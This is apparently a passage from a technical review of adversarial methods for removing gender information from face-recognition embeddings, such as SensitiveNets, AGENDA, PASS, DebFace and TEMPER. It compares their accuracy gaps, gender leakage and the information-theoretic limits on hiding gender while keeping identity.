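| none | 0 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 | 97.4% |
| men | 1 | 92.1% | 88.8% | 3.3 | 56.0% |
| men | 2 | 89.6% | 87.2% | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| men | 3 | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 | 56.0% |
| women | 1 | 93.6% | 87.3% | 6.3 | 68.5% |
| women | 2 | 92.9% | 85.2% | 7.7 | 44.0% |
| women | 3 | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 | 44.0% |

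At a penalty weight of 3, penalising men narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more for men (6.4 points) than for women (3.6 points). Penalising women lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for women and 1.9 points for men, so the gap nearly doubled. No setting with a penalty improved accuracy for either gender.

ResNet-18 showed the same pattern at slightly lower accuracy. It started at 92.0% for men and 87.4% for women, again a gap of 4.6 points. With a penalty weight of 3 on men, accuracy was 87.8% for men and 85.1% for women, a gap of 2.7 points. With the same weight on women, it was 91.1% for men and 83.5% for women, a gap of 7.6 points. Cherepanova and colleagues give no error bars, and a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance. But as the penalty weight rose, the gap moved steadily in the same direction in both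 networks, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

The published version of SensitiveNets used "male" as its fixed answer. In this experiment, that choice penalises women and widens the gap. Morales and colleagues reported a single verification figure for men and women combined, so it is unknown whether the choice had the same effect in their original tests.

### Which photos the penalty changes

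The formula averages the penalty over all $N$ photos, but the results table refers to penalising men or women, and captions elsewhere in the paper describe the gender as the subgroup of images used in the adversarial term. The two descriptions are compatible in practice because the penalty is small for any photo that the adversary already assigns to the fixed gender.

The raw score also has to move further for some photos than for others. Suppose the fixed answer is "female", and the adversary gives $P(\text{female}) = 0.97$ for a woman's photo and 0.03 for a man's. The target probability of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2. The woman's photo starts at 3.5 and has to move down by 1.3, while the man's starts at −3.5 and has to move up by 5.7, more than four times as far. "Penalising men" therefore means choosing "female" as the fixed answer, whether or not the code also includes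 women's photos in the average.

The choice between the two readings could still matter later in training. Once men's embeddings have moved towards women's, the adversary's predictions for women become less confident too. If $P(\text{female})$ for a woman's photo drops from 0.97 to 0.6, the photo's penalty term rises from 0.07 to 0.26. A penalty averaged over all photos would then act on women's embeddings as well.

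### Why both genders lose accuracy

The penalised gender loses the most accuracy because the removal network has to alter whatever distinguishes that gender's embeddings from those of the other gender. Some of that information also distinguishes people within the gender. Traces of a beard, for example, may indicate both that a photo shows a man and which man it shows. If the network suppresses them, men become harder to tell apart.

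The other gender loses accuracy too, probably for two reasons. The same removal network transforms every embedding, so a change that hides gender in men's photos also affects women's photos. Men's embeddings also move into the region that women's embeddings occupy, so a man's photo can become the nearest neighbour of a woman's. Cherepanova and colleagues do not report how many of the new errors confuse a woman with a man, so the relative importance of these two effects is unclear.

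Their results on the training photos complicate this account. For these photos, they measured how often the CosFace head classified the person correctly, instead of searching for the nearest embedding. With ResNet-152 and a penalty weight of 3 on men, this accuracy fell from 99.5% to 90.6% for men and from 98.7% to 87.8% for women. Women lost more accuracy even though the penalty was on men, and the same happened with ResNet-18. The head may compensate for some of the damage to men's embeddings, because it learns separate weights for each person in the training data. The head isn't used when the system compares new people, so the test results are the ones that matter for a working system.

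### A female majority in the training data

Cherepanova and colleagues argue that adversarial training can unintentionally disadvantage men. About 56% of the people in their training data are women, so if the embeddings contained no gender information, the adversary's best strategy would be to answer "female" every time. They argue that the encoder can bring about this result only by making men's embeddings look like women's, which mainly harms recognition of men.

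The first half of the argument is sound, but the second does not follow from it. An adversary that cannot distinguish the embeddings by gender predicts "female" because women are the majority. It would make the same prediction whether the encoder had moved men's embeddings towards women's, women's towards men's, or both towards some region in between.

There is a weaker reason to expect men to be harmed more. The recognition loss is averaged over all training photos, so distorting men, the smaller group, adds less to it than distorting women by the same amount. Other parts of the loss can outweigh this effect. In the experiment, the fixed answer easily did so, since a penalty on women harmed women most even though they were the majority.

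Imbalance in the training data is easier to avoid than the effect of a fixed answer. Öztürk and colleagues draw equal numbers of women and men for every training step, so that an adversary with no gender information would do no better by guessing one gender than the other. Balanced data would not make a fixed-answer penalty affect women and men equally, because the penalty itself still favours one gender.

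### Whether the gender information is gone

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong penalty reduces the adversary to random guessing and makes the embeddings "gender-independent", but the adversary's accuracy does not support the second claim. It settled at 56.0% with men penalised and 44.0% with women penalised. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as expected if the adversary answered "female" for every photo in one case and "male" in the other. The caption of their table also states that the adversary predicts a fixed gender for all images when the penalty is large enough.

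On this reading, 56.0% is the share of test photos that show women. The paper does not give this share, but the inference is plausible because women make up 51.3% of the people in the test set and, in these data, have more photos per person than men on average.

Embeddings can still contain gender information when the adversary gives the same answer for every photo. Suppose the adversary assigns $P(\text{female}) = 0.9$ to every woman's photo and 0.7 to every man's. Both probabilities exceed 0.5, so it answers "female" every time, and its accuracy is 56%. But a threshold of 0.8 would separate women from men without error. Even if the adversary assigned the same probability to every photo, a new classifier might still predict gender from a feature of the embeddings that the adversary did not use.

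The adversary's 44.0% accuracy is below the 56% it could have reached by ignoring the embeddings and answering "female" for every photo, so it had not found its best response by the end of training. Its low accuracy may reflect how the penalty steered this classifier more than what the embeddings contain. Only an attacker trained afterwards on the finished embeddings could settle this, and Cherepanova and colleagues report none.

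The adversary's accuracy also does not reflect much of the penalty's effect. With men penalised, it was already 56.0% at a weight of 1 and stayed there at 2 and 3, while men's recognition accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.7%. The penalty can keep acting after the adversary's answers have become constant. For example, if the adversary assigns $P(\text{female}) = 0.6$ to every photo, it always answers "female", but the penalty still pushes the probability towards 0.9. It is unclear from the reported figures whether the additional loss in recognition accuracy came with any further removal of gender information.

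### Label flipping as a comparison

A much simpler method in the same paper, label flipping, narrowed the gap just as much while losing far less accuracy. Cherepanova and colleagues trained the recognition network with some of the men's photos each labelled as a different man, chosen at random, and kept the women's labels correct. This method needs no adversary. The next table compares it with the penalty on men, using ResNet-152 and the same 1,000 test people.

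| Method | Men | Women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal network, penalty weight 0 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 |
| Removal network, penalty weight 3 on men | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary training, no labels flipped | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| 30% of men's labels flipped | 94.9% | 91.8% | 3.1 |
| 50% of men's labels flipped | 93.2% | 91.4% | 1.8 |

Both methods reached a gap of 1.8 points, but label flipping left accuracy 5.5 points higher for both men and women. The starting points differ slightly, probably because the penalty experiment adds a removal network even at a weight of zero, but this accounts for only about one of the 5.5 points. From its own starting point, label flipping lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for men and raised it by 0.7 for women, whereas the penalty lowered it by 6.4 points for men and 3.6 for women.

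With ResNet-18, flipping half of the men's labels reduced the accuracy gap from 4.6 to 1.3 points, with 90.0% for men and 88.7% for women. Cherepanova and colleagues call the method's success surprising and do not explain why women's accuracy rises. Most of the narrowing still comes from lower accuracy for men, and narrowing the gap this way does not necessarily benefit anyone.

Label flipping does not replace adversarial removal where the aim is privacy, because it does not discourage the network from encoding gender. It also requires retraining the recognition network, which means enrolling everyone again. However, it is a fair standard of comparison for narrowing the accuracy gap, and in this experiment the fixed-answer penalty was much less effective at that than label flipping.

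The advantage of label flipping did not hold across other networks. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) applied label flipping and SensitiveNets to eight networks, four trained on VGGFace2 and four on CelebA, with equal representation of women and men. They measured rank-1 error and rank disparity. To calculate rank disparity, they counted, for each photo, how many images of other people lie closer to it than the nearest image of the same person, then took the difference between the average counts for men and for women. A rank disparity of zero means equal treatment on this measure.

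Label flipping raised the error in all eight networks and reduced the disparity in only three. The results varied widely even among similar networks trained on CelebA. In one, the disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03 while the error rose from 3.25% to 5.20%. In another, the disparity rose from 1.96 to 4.50 and the error from 3.22% to 12.42%. SensitiveNets usually changed both measures less. It reduced the disparity in four networks, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and it raised the error in five of the eight. With an ArcFace network trained on CelebA, it improved both measures, lowering the error from 11.30% to 9.10% and the disparity from 4.6 to 3.0. With the VGGFace2 network that had the lowest disparity, it worsened both, raising the error from 3.66% to 6.20% and the disparity from 0.23 to 0.41.

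## Penalising both genders: AGENDA, PASS and DebFace

AGENDA, PASS and DebFace, published between 2019 and 2021, all use a two-sided penalty, which is lowest when the adversary gives each gender a probability of 50%. The penalty therefore acts on photos of both women and men. AGENDA and PASS add a small transform to an already trained recognition network, whereas DebFace trains the whole network. The penalty reduces accuracy by different amounts for women and men, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on the recognition network.

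### AGENDA step by step

AGENDA (Adversarial Gender De-biasing Algorithm) is the method that Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2020. Its transform is a single layer that halves the embedding to 256 numbers. An identity classifier on top keeps the transformed embeddings useful for recognition, with an ordinary classification loss and no margin. Alongside it sits an ensemble of $K$ adversaries, each a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The transform and the identity classifier minimise

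$$L = L_{\text{id}} + \lambda \max_{k=1,\dots,K} T^{(k)}_{50/50}$$

where $T^{(k)}_{50/50}$ is the 50/50 cross-entropy for adversary $k$.

Suppose three adversaries give a man's photo probabilities of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.97 of being male. Their terms are 0.69, 0.71 and 1.77. The penalty is the largest of these, so only the third adversary affects the transform. An average would be 1.06, and the two adversaries the transform has already fooled would dilute the third's effect. The term contains no gender label, so the maximum selects the most confident adversary, whether or not it is right.

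Training has four stages:

1. The transform and the identity classifier train on identity alone for 66,000 steps.
2. The adversaries train from scratch on the transformed embeddings for 30,000 steps, while the transform stays fixed.
3. The transform and the identity classifier train on the combined loss for 1,200 steps, while the adversaries stay fixed.
4. One adversary trains for up to 2,000 steps, while everything else stays fixed. It stops early if it reaches a set accuracy on validation photos.

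Stages 3 and 4 then alternate, using a different adversary each time. After a set number of rounds, all adversaries restart from random weights, as in stage 2.

Dhar and colleagues applied AGENDA to two networks, ArcFace and Crystalface. For Crystalface they used five adversaries and a penalty weight of 1. For ArcFace they used a penalty weight of 10 and only one adversary, so taking the maximum over adversaries had no effect. They stopped training the adversaries early, at an accuracy of 90% for ArcFace and 80% for Crystalface. The theoretical guarantee requires the adversary's best response, and an adversary stopped at these accuracies may still be well short of it.

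The training photos show 39,712 men and 18,308 women, with gender labels from an automatic classifier. Dhar and colleagues balanced every batch by gender in all four stages.

### Results on IJB-C

To measure how much gender information remained, Dhar and colleagues trained a logistic-regression attacker on 60,000 IJB-C photos and tested it on 20,000 photos of other people, with equal numbers of women and men in both sets. They compared AGENDA with a simple baseline, CorrPCA. CorrPCA splits the embedding into its 512 principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most, and deletes those whose correlation with gender is at least 0.1. This removed 8 components from ArcFace and 25 from Crystalface.

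| Network | Embeddings | Attacker's accuracy | TMR at FMR $10^{-5}$, men / women | TMR at FMR $10^{-3}$, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | untreated | 76.0% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 96% |
| ArcFace | CorrPCA | 72.3% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 96% |
| ArcFace | AGENDA | 64.0% | 90% / 89% | 96% / 95% |
| Crystalface | untreated | 80.5% | 84% / 80% | 96% / 93% |
| Crystalface | CorrPCA | 75.7% | 84% / 81% | 95% / 93% |
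| Crystalface | AGENDA | 67.3% | 67% / 67% | 92% / 90% |

On both networks, AGENDA removed a little under half of the attacker's advantage over guessing. But logistic regression is a weak attacker that misses much of the gender information even in untreated ArcFace embeddings. After AGENDA, it correctly classified 79% of the men in the ArcFace test but only 49% of the women, so it labelled most faces male.

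Recognition accuracy fell much more for Crystalface than for ArcFace. At an FMR of $10^{-5}$, ArcFace lost 2 points for men and 1 for women, while Crystalface lost 17 and 13. Crystalface's accuracy gap between genders disappeared, but only because it now missed a third of same-person pairs for both. At $10^{-6}$, it recognised 32% of same-person pairs for both genders, down from 67% for men and 63% for women.

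The most encouraging result is also at $10^{-6}$, where ArcFace's TMR rose from 74% to 79% for women and fell from 82% to 81% for men. But the test has only about 2.1 million pairs of women, so roughly two different-person pairs determine the threshold for women, and one unusual pair could produce a change of this size.

The test also leaves out every pair of a woman and a man, so it doesn't measure the full effect on accuracy. If the transform makes women's and men's embeddings more alike, it could cause false matches between them, which would not appear in the results.

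### Why Crystalface lost more

Dhar and colleagues attribute the difference to where each network stores gender information. They computed the principal components of 80,000 IJB-C embeddings and measured how strongly each correlates with gender. The first 256 components carry most of the identity information, and they generally correlated more strongly with gender in Crystalface than in ArcFace. Suppressing gender in Crystalface would then damage more of the information that distinguishes people.

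The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because Crystalface had five adversaries and ArcFace had one. When Dhar and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 10 for Crystalface, both the accuracy gap and the TMR fell. The gap reached zero with four adversaries, and adding more only lowered the TMR further. The number of adversaries made little difference for ArcFace. With five adversaries on each network, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 generally reduced both the gap and the TMR.

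Crystalface embeddings normally go through a learned projection to 128 numbers before comparison, which separates people better. Dhar and colleagues applied this projection with and without AGENDA. At an FMR of $10^{-5}$, AGENDA then lowered the TMR from 88% to 75% for men and from 84% to 73% for women. The projection recovered some of the accuracy lost to AGENDA but reopened a 2-point accuracy gap between men and women. Dhar and colleagues did not report how well an attacker could infer gender from the projected embeddings.

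### PASS and training one adversary at a time

*PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) extended AGENDA to attributes with more than two categories. PASS, short for Protected Attribute Suppression System, keeps AGENDA's transform, its four stages and the penalty from the most confident adversary. Each adversary has two hidden layers, and for an attribute with $N$ categories, the target probability for each category is $1/N$. For gender, the ensemble has three adversaries on ArcFace and four on Crystalface.

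Both methods train only one adversary per round, and PASS explains the reason and tests it. If all the adversaries retrain together, they can stop detecting gender in the region of the embedding space where they used to find it, and the information can return there without penalty. When only one retrains, the others still detect gender in the old region, so the penalty rises if the transform encodes gender either there or in the region the retrained adversary now uses.

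An ensemble of $K$ adversaries can guard against the last $K$ ways the network hid gender information. Dhar and colleagues note in the AGENDA paper that the ideal ensemble would have one adversary for every round of training, but this would take too much memory and time.

The table compares the two schedules. The attacker is a neural network with two hidden layers, which is stronger than the logistic regression used to test AGENDA. MultiPASS, in the fourth row, removes race as well as gender.

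| Network | Embeddings | Attacker's accuracy | TMR at FMR $10^{-5}$, men / women | TMR at FMR $10^{-3}$, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | untreated | 82.1% | 92.1% / 90.0% | 96.9% / 95.6% |
| ArcFace | PASS, all adversaries each round | 81.8% | 92.2% / 90.0% | 96.9% / 95.6% |
| ArcFace | PASS, one adversary each round | 73.7% | 90.0% / 88.1% | 95.7% / 94.7% |
| ArcFace | MultiPASS | 68.4% | 87.1% / 87.4% | 95.3% / 93.6% |
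| Crystalface | untreated | 86.7% | 83.6% / 80.6% | 95.2% / 92.4% |
| Crystalface | PASS, all adversaries each round | 86.4% | 83.4% / 80.6% | 95.2% / 92.4% |
| Crystalface | PASS, one adversary each round | 80.5% | 75.1% / 74.9% | 90.9% / 90.9% |

Training all the adversaries each round removed almost no gender information and barely reduced accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that the schedule changes how strongly the penalty acts, but not that training one adversary at a time gives more privacy for the same loss of accuracy. Showing that would require raising the penalty weight for the other schedule until both lost the same amount of accuracy.

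The embeddings produced with all adversaries passed through the same layer, which reduces 512 numbers to 256, yet gender remained as readable as before. The smaller size alone therefore does not explain the leakage reduction in PASS.

For ArcFace, PASS barely changed the accuracy gap between men and women. The gap narrowed from 2.1 to 1.9 points at an FMR of $10^{-5}$ and from 1.3 to 1.0 at $10^{-3}$, but widened from 1.5 to 2.3 at $10^{-4}$. For Crystalface, PASS nearly closed the gap at all three FMRs, but accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points for men and 2 to 6 for women.

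Dhar and colleagues also report the TMR on all pairs in the protocol, not only same-gender pairs. For ArcFace, it fell from 92.9% to 91.9% at $10^{-5}$ and from 97.4% to 96.2% at $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$, this loss is smaller than the loss within either gender. At $10^{-3}$, it equals the loss for men (1.2 points) and slightly exceeds the loss for women (0.9 points). False matches between women and men therefore don't seem to have added much to the loss. But gender was still partly readable, and removing it completely could produce more of these false matches.

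They summarise the exchange in a single score, the bias performance coefficient:

$$\text{BPC} = \frac{\text{gap before} - \text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}} - \frac{\text{TMR before} - \text{TMR after}}{\text{TMR before}}$$

BPC can be high even when recognition gets worse for both genders, because it gives a small gap between them as much weight as the whole TMR. For Crystalface at $10^{-3}$, PASS closed a gap of 2.8 points while the overall TMR fell from 95.1% to 91.0%. The BPC is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, although the system recognises both women and men less often.

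### Removing several attributes at once

MultiPASS has a separate ensemble for each attribute, and the loss adds the two penalties with their own weights:

$$L = L_{\text{id}} + \lambda_a \max_k T_a^{(k)} + \lambda_b \max_k T_b^{(k)}$$

In the experiments, one ensemble predicts gender and the other predicts race in four categories. Dhar and colleagues used race as a proxy for skin tone because they had no large training set with skin tone labels. They trained MultiPASS on about 1.3 million photos of 28,000 people, with race labels from the dataset and gender labels from an automatic classifier.

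MultiPASS left less gender information than PASS trained on gender alone. An attacker predicting gender was 68.4% accurate instead of 73.7% on ArcFace, and 76.3% instead of 80.5% on Crystalface. On ArcFace, the accuracy of an attacker predicting three levels of skin tone fell from 87.2% to 79.2%, still far above the 33% expected from guessing.

It is unclear why the second ensemble helped to hide gender. Race and gender may share directions in the embedding, but MultiPASS was also trained on different photos and with a larger total penalty. MultiPASS also reduced accuracy more than PASS did. For Crystalface at an FMR of $10^{-5}$, the overall TMR was 83.3% without treatment, 76.1% with PASS and 70.8% with MultiPASS.

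### DebFace: training the whole network

*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) trains a network called DebFace end to end. DebFace has a 50-layer ArcFace-type encoder that outputs four parts of 512 numbers each, for identity, gender, age and race. Each part has its own classifier, and is trained to predict its own label while giving the other three classifiers no useful information.

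DebFace penalises gender information in the identity part with the same 50/50 cross-entropy as AGENDA, but it trains its gender classifier only on the gender part and then applies it to the identity part. The encoder could therefore satisfy the penalty by storing gender in the identity part in a form that this classifier cannot detect.

An additional classifier partly addresses this weakness. It receives all four parts together and predicts whether they come from the same photo or from a random mixture of photos. The encoder is trained to make the two cases indistinguishable. If even a perfect classifier could not tell them apart, the identity part would carry no information about the gender part.

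Gong and colleagues trained DebFace on MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photos, after labelling gender, age and race with separate networks. They compared it with BaseFace, the same type of network trained only to recognise people. A newly trained two-layer attacker predicted gender with 95.3% accuracy from BaseFace embeddings and 73.4% from the identity part of DebFace's. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 61.8% for race and from 78.1% to 49.9% for age. DebFace removed much of the information about these attributes from the identity part, but not all of it.

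DebFace also includes a small network that combines the identity, gender and race parts into a new embedding, DemoID. Comparing DemoID's accuracy with that of the identity part alone shows how much recognition depended on the removed information.

| Embedding | LFW accuracy | IJB-C TMR at FMR $10^{-5}$ | IJB-C TMR at FMR $10^{-4}$ | IJB-C TMR at FMR $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseFace | 99.38% | 80.2% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
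| DebFace, identity part | 98.97% | 82.0% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| DemoID | 99.50% | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |

At $10^{-3}$, DebFace lost 3.4 points, and DemoID recovered all of them. This fits the view that gender and race help tell people apart, although DemoID also benefits from an extra network and another round of training. At $10^{-5}$, DebFace was slightly better than BaseFace, which would not be expected if DebFace had only lost useful information. Gong and colleagues report the improvement without explaining it.

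They traced part of the loss in accuracy to confusions between groups. At an FMR of 1%, a larger share of DebFace's false matches than BaseFace's were between people of different races or ages. They did not report this for women and men, but the mechanism would be the same, because a system that no longer encodes a difference cannot use it to reject a match.

DebFace also made results more even across groups. Gong and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the average TMR over all FMRs, and found that its standard deviation between women and men fell from 0.50 to 0.15 percentage points. The AUC gives little weight to strict thresholds, so accuracy can still differ noticeably at an FMR of $10^{-5}$ even when the difference in AUC is small.

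In *PASS*, Dhar and colleagues compare their method with DebFace at an FMR of $10^{-3}$, where PASS reaches 96.2% on ArcFace and DebFace reaches 89.5%. Most of that difference comes from the starting networks, which reached 97.4% and 92.9% without removal. Removal lowered these figures by 1.2 points for PASS and 3.4 points for DebFace, which also hides age and race.

PASS takes less compute to train than DebFace. According to the supplement to *PASS* (2021), its version for gender on ArcFace has about 254,000 trainable weights, not counting the identity classifier, compared with 11 million for DebFace.

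### A newer two-sided method: TEMPER

Öztürk and colleagues proposed TEMPER in 2026, a post-hoc method with a linear transform and an entropy penalty. It differs from PASS mainly in how it protects identity. The transform starts from the leading principal components of the embeddings, so the transformed embeddings already distinguish people before the adversary acts. An additional term then keeps photos of the same person about as similar as they were:

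$$L_{\text{rel}} = \text{average of } \left(r_i \cdot r_j - x_i \cdot x_j\right)^2 \text{ over same-person pairs}$$

$x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine similarity of two original embeddings, and $r_i \cdot r_j$ is the cosine similarity of the transformed ones. If the original embeddings of two photos of a person have a similarity of 0.7, representation collapse would raise it to 1 and add a penalty of 0.09 for that pair.

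TEMPER also stores transformed embeddings from the 256 most recent batches and trains its adversary on them together with new ones. This serves the same purpose as the frozen adversaries in PASS, because a single classifier keeps training on the ways earlier embeddings encoded gender. With the similarity term in place, however, using the stored embeddings changed leakage and TMR for gender by less than 3 points.

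The starting weights mattered much more. With embeddings of 42 numbers and a penalty weight of 30, TEMPER had a TMR of 81.0% at an FMR of $10^{-3}$ and a leakage of 51.7%. With random starting weights, the TMR was similar, at 81.9%, but leakage rose to 65.8%. Without the similarity term and the memory, a random start reduced the TMR to 1.7%, and leakage was still 71.8%.

TEMPER's best TMR with leakage of at most 52.5% was 82.4%, compared with 97.6% for untreated embeddings. Adversarial training accounted for only part of the reduction in leakage. With embeddings of 22 numbers, more than 80% of the reduction came from keeping only the leading principal components, a step that uses no gender labels. With 42 numbers and a penalty weight of 3, adversarial training contributed 39%.

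Outside face recognition, *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the starting network. It tested PASS and another adversarial method, an encoder-decoder, on embeddings of voices, gaze, gait and typing. For one voice network, the encoder-decoder lowered gender accuracy from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. For one typing network, the same method raised gender accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2% and the equal error rate from 8.1% to 11.6%.

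### Which gender loses more accuracy

In the CelebA experiment with a one-sided penalty, the penalised gender always lost more recognition accuracy on new people. A 50/50 target doesn't single out either gender, but men still usually lost more in the tests of AGENDA and PASS. The next table gives the change in TMR in percentage points.

| Method and network | Men, FMR $10^{-5}$ | Women, FMR $10^{-5}$ | Men, FMR $10^{-3}$ | Women, FMR $10^{-3}$ |
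|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENDA, ArcFace | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| AGENDA, Crystalface | −17 | −13 | −4 | −3 |
| PASS, ArcFace | −2.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| PASS, Crystalface | −8.5 | −5.7 | −4.3 | −1.5 |

One possible cause, at least in AGENDA, is the balanced batches. The training set has more than twice as many men as women, so when women fill half of each batch, the average woman appears about 2.2 times as often as the average man. This gives each woman more weight in the recognition loss, which could protect women's accuracy even without an adversary. A run with balanced batches and a penalty weight of zero would separate the effect of balancing from that of the adversary, but the AGENDA paper doesn't report one.

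Balanced batches are still the right choice for a 50/50 target. If the adversary trained on data with 68% men, its best prediction for an embedding without gender information would be 68% male. The encoder could then bring that prediction to 50% only by moving embeddings to regions where a woman's embedding is about twice as likely to fall as a man's.

Suppose an adversary trained on balanced data gives the correct gender a probability of 0.97, which puts the raw scores for both women's and men's photos 3.5 away from the target. The male majority would shift the scores by about 0.8 towards "male", leaving men's 4.3 from the target and women's 2.7. A penalty meant to be two-sided would thus act more strongly on men.

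### What the published results cannot settle

The experiments on one-sided and two-sided penalties have too little in common to rank the penalties by their published accuracy. The CelebA experiment measured rank-1 accuracy on 1,000 people with networks trained on about 9,000. AGENDA and PASS started from networks trained on tens of thousands of people and measured the TMR on IJB-C, and a loss of 6 points in rank-1 accuracy has no fixed equivalent in TMR.

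The gender tests differ even more. The CelebA experiment reports results only for the adversary used in training, while AGENDA uses a logistic regression and PASS and DebFace use small neural networks. The gender accuracies of 64.0% for AGENDA and 73.7% for PASS on ArcFace embeddings therefore do not show that AGENDA removes more gender information. On untreated embeddings, the attacker used for PASS reached only 82.1%, whereas Öztürk and colleagues obtained 96.0% from ArcFace on IJB-C. When they tested both kinds of penalty with the same attackers, the attackers still predicted gender with at least 91% accuracy after either PASS or SensitiveNets.

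## Why an embedding that identifies a person also reveals gender

No removal method can take all gender information out of an embedding and still let a system identify everyone. In these datasets each person has one gender label, so anyone who can identify a person can look up their gender. Öztürk and colleagues point out that an embedding that identifies a person with certainty cannot be independent of gender. This mainly helps attackers who already have labelled embeddings of the same people. Hiding gender from other attackers is a weaker goal, and this argument does not establish how much recognition accuracy it would sacrifice.

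### The bound

Let $Y$ be the identity of the person in a randomly chosen photo, $G$ their gender and $Z$ the transformed embedding. Since $Y$ determines $G$, the pair $(Y, G)$ contains no more information than $Y$ alone, and the mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y,G;Z) = I(G;Z) + I(Y;Z \mid G)$$

The last term measures how well the embedding distinguishes people of the same gender. It cannot exceed $H(Y \mid G)$, the uncertainty about identity that remains once the gender is known, which equals $H(Y) - H(G)$. Therefore

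$$I(Y;Z) \le H(Y) - H(G) + I(G;Z)$$

An equivalent form is $H(G \mid Z) \le H(Y \mid Z)$, which means that, given the embedding, gender is never more uncertain than identity. If women and men are equally frequent, gender has 1 bit of entropy. An embedding that leaves only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about identity therefore contains at least 0.8 bits of information about gender.

*Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (Zamani and Skoglund, 2024) gives the same bound for any private quantity and any useful one. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) treats the bound more fully and includes conditions under which an ideal mechanism attains it. It is enough that the useful quantity determines the private one, as identity determines gender. The mechanism starts from the useful quantity itself, whereas a face recognition network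 has only a photo and may fall well short of the bound.

### A thousand people

If 500 men and 500 women all appear equally often, identity carries $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits. An embedding that is strictly independent of gender can carry at most 8.97 bits about identity. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) and other work in information theory call this independence perfect privacy.

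Losing this one bit in ten limits rank-1 accuracy to 50%. Whatever the embedding, the probability that the photo shows a man is still 50%, divided among the 500 men. No individual man can therefore have a probability above 50%, and the same holds for each woman, so the system's best guess is right at most half the time. The limit would be the same with a million people.

A simple code reaches the limit by pairing each man with one woman and giving both the same embedding, which no other pair shares. The embedding then reveals nothing about gender. The system can always narrow the search to two people, but it has to guess between them.

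Verification has no comparable limit. With the same code, a verifier accepts every same-person pair of photos and falsely accepts each person as only one of the 999 others, always someone of the other gender. That is a TMR of 100% at an FMR of about 0.1%. Öztürk and colleagues conclude from the dependence between identity and gender that removing gender information lowers verification accuracy, but the dependence alone does not imply a large loss. This example does not show whether a network could learn anything like this pairing and extend it to people who enrol later.

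### Attackers who hold labelled photos of the same people

Suppose an attacker has a gallery of photos of the enrolled people, knows each person's gender, and can run the network and the transform. The attacker transforms the gallery photos, finds the one whose embedding is nearest to a stolen embedding, and takes that person's gender as the answer. This answer is correct whenever the system would identify the person correctly, and also when the nearest photo shows someone else of the same gender. If rank-1 accuracy is 94% and half of the wrong matches are to people of the same gender, the attacker would be right 97% of the time.

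This argument contradicts the claim that the CelebA embeddings trained with the fixed-answer penalty were "gender-independent". At the highest penalty weight on men, the ResNet-152 embeddings still had a rank-1 accuracy of 87.7% for men and 85.9% for women. An attacker with a labelled gallery of the test people could therefore predict gender with a balanced accuracy of at least 86.8%. With the penalty on women, rank-1 accuracy was 92.2% for men and 83.8% for women, so the attacker's balanced accuracy would be at least 88.0%. These minimums follow from the published recognition results; Cherepanova and colleagues did not run such an attack.

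Strict independence would have required far lower recognition accuracy. If the embeddings of the test people held no gender information, the system would name a man for the same share $p$ of men's and women's photos. Accuracy could then be at most $p$ on men and $1 - p$ on women, so the two could not add up to more than 100%. In the experiment they added up to 173.6% and 176.0%.

Öztürk and colleagues also give an inequality that converts a balanced accuracy $b$ above 50% into a minimum amount of information. For two equally frequent genders it is

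$$I(G;Z) \ge 1 - h(b) \text{ bits}, \qquad h(b) = -b\log_2 b - (1-b)\log_2(1-b)$$

A balanced accuracy of 86.8% implies at least 0.44 bits, close to half of all the gender information there is.

Cherepanova and colleagues make the related point that, with balanced groups and no gender information in the embeddings, no classifier can assign any label to men and women at different rates. A person's name is also a label, so the system would have to label men's photos "Anna" as often as women's, and at least half of those labels would be wrong.

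### Protection from strangers

The bound allows gender to be hidden from an attacker who has no labelled embedding of the person. For example, a hypothetical system could assign each person a random 128-bit number at enrolment and compute that number from any later photo of them. The number would identify practically everyone, but a classifier trained on other people's numbers would predict a new person's gender no better than chance, because the numbers are assigned independently of gender.

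This is consistent with the bound, which concerns a fixed set of people. Each enrolled person's number determines their gender, but only someone with a list of numbers and genders can infer one from the other. For a person missing from the list, the number is uninformative about gender.

Öztürk and colleagues explicitly adopt this weaker goal. Their attackers train on labelled embeddings of some people and predict the gender of others, so leakage near 50% does not measure protection against an attacker who has a labelled photo of the same person. This restriction is reasonable for privacy, because an attacker who can match a stolen embedding to a known person has already identified them, and gender is a small part of what the attacker learns. Removal can still protect people whose photos the attacker does not have.

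However, a face recognition network is unlikely to behave like the random code, because it tends to place people who look alike close together, and they are usually of the same gender. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) tested five commercial face recognition algorithms. All five gave two different people higher similarity scores when they shared a gender and race, though most of the variation in scores had other causes.

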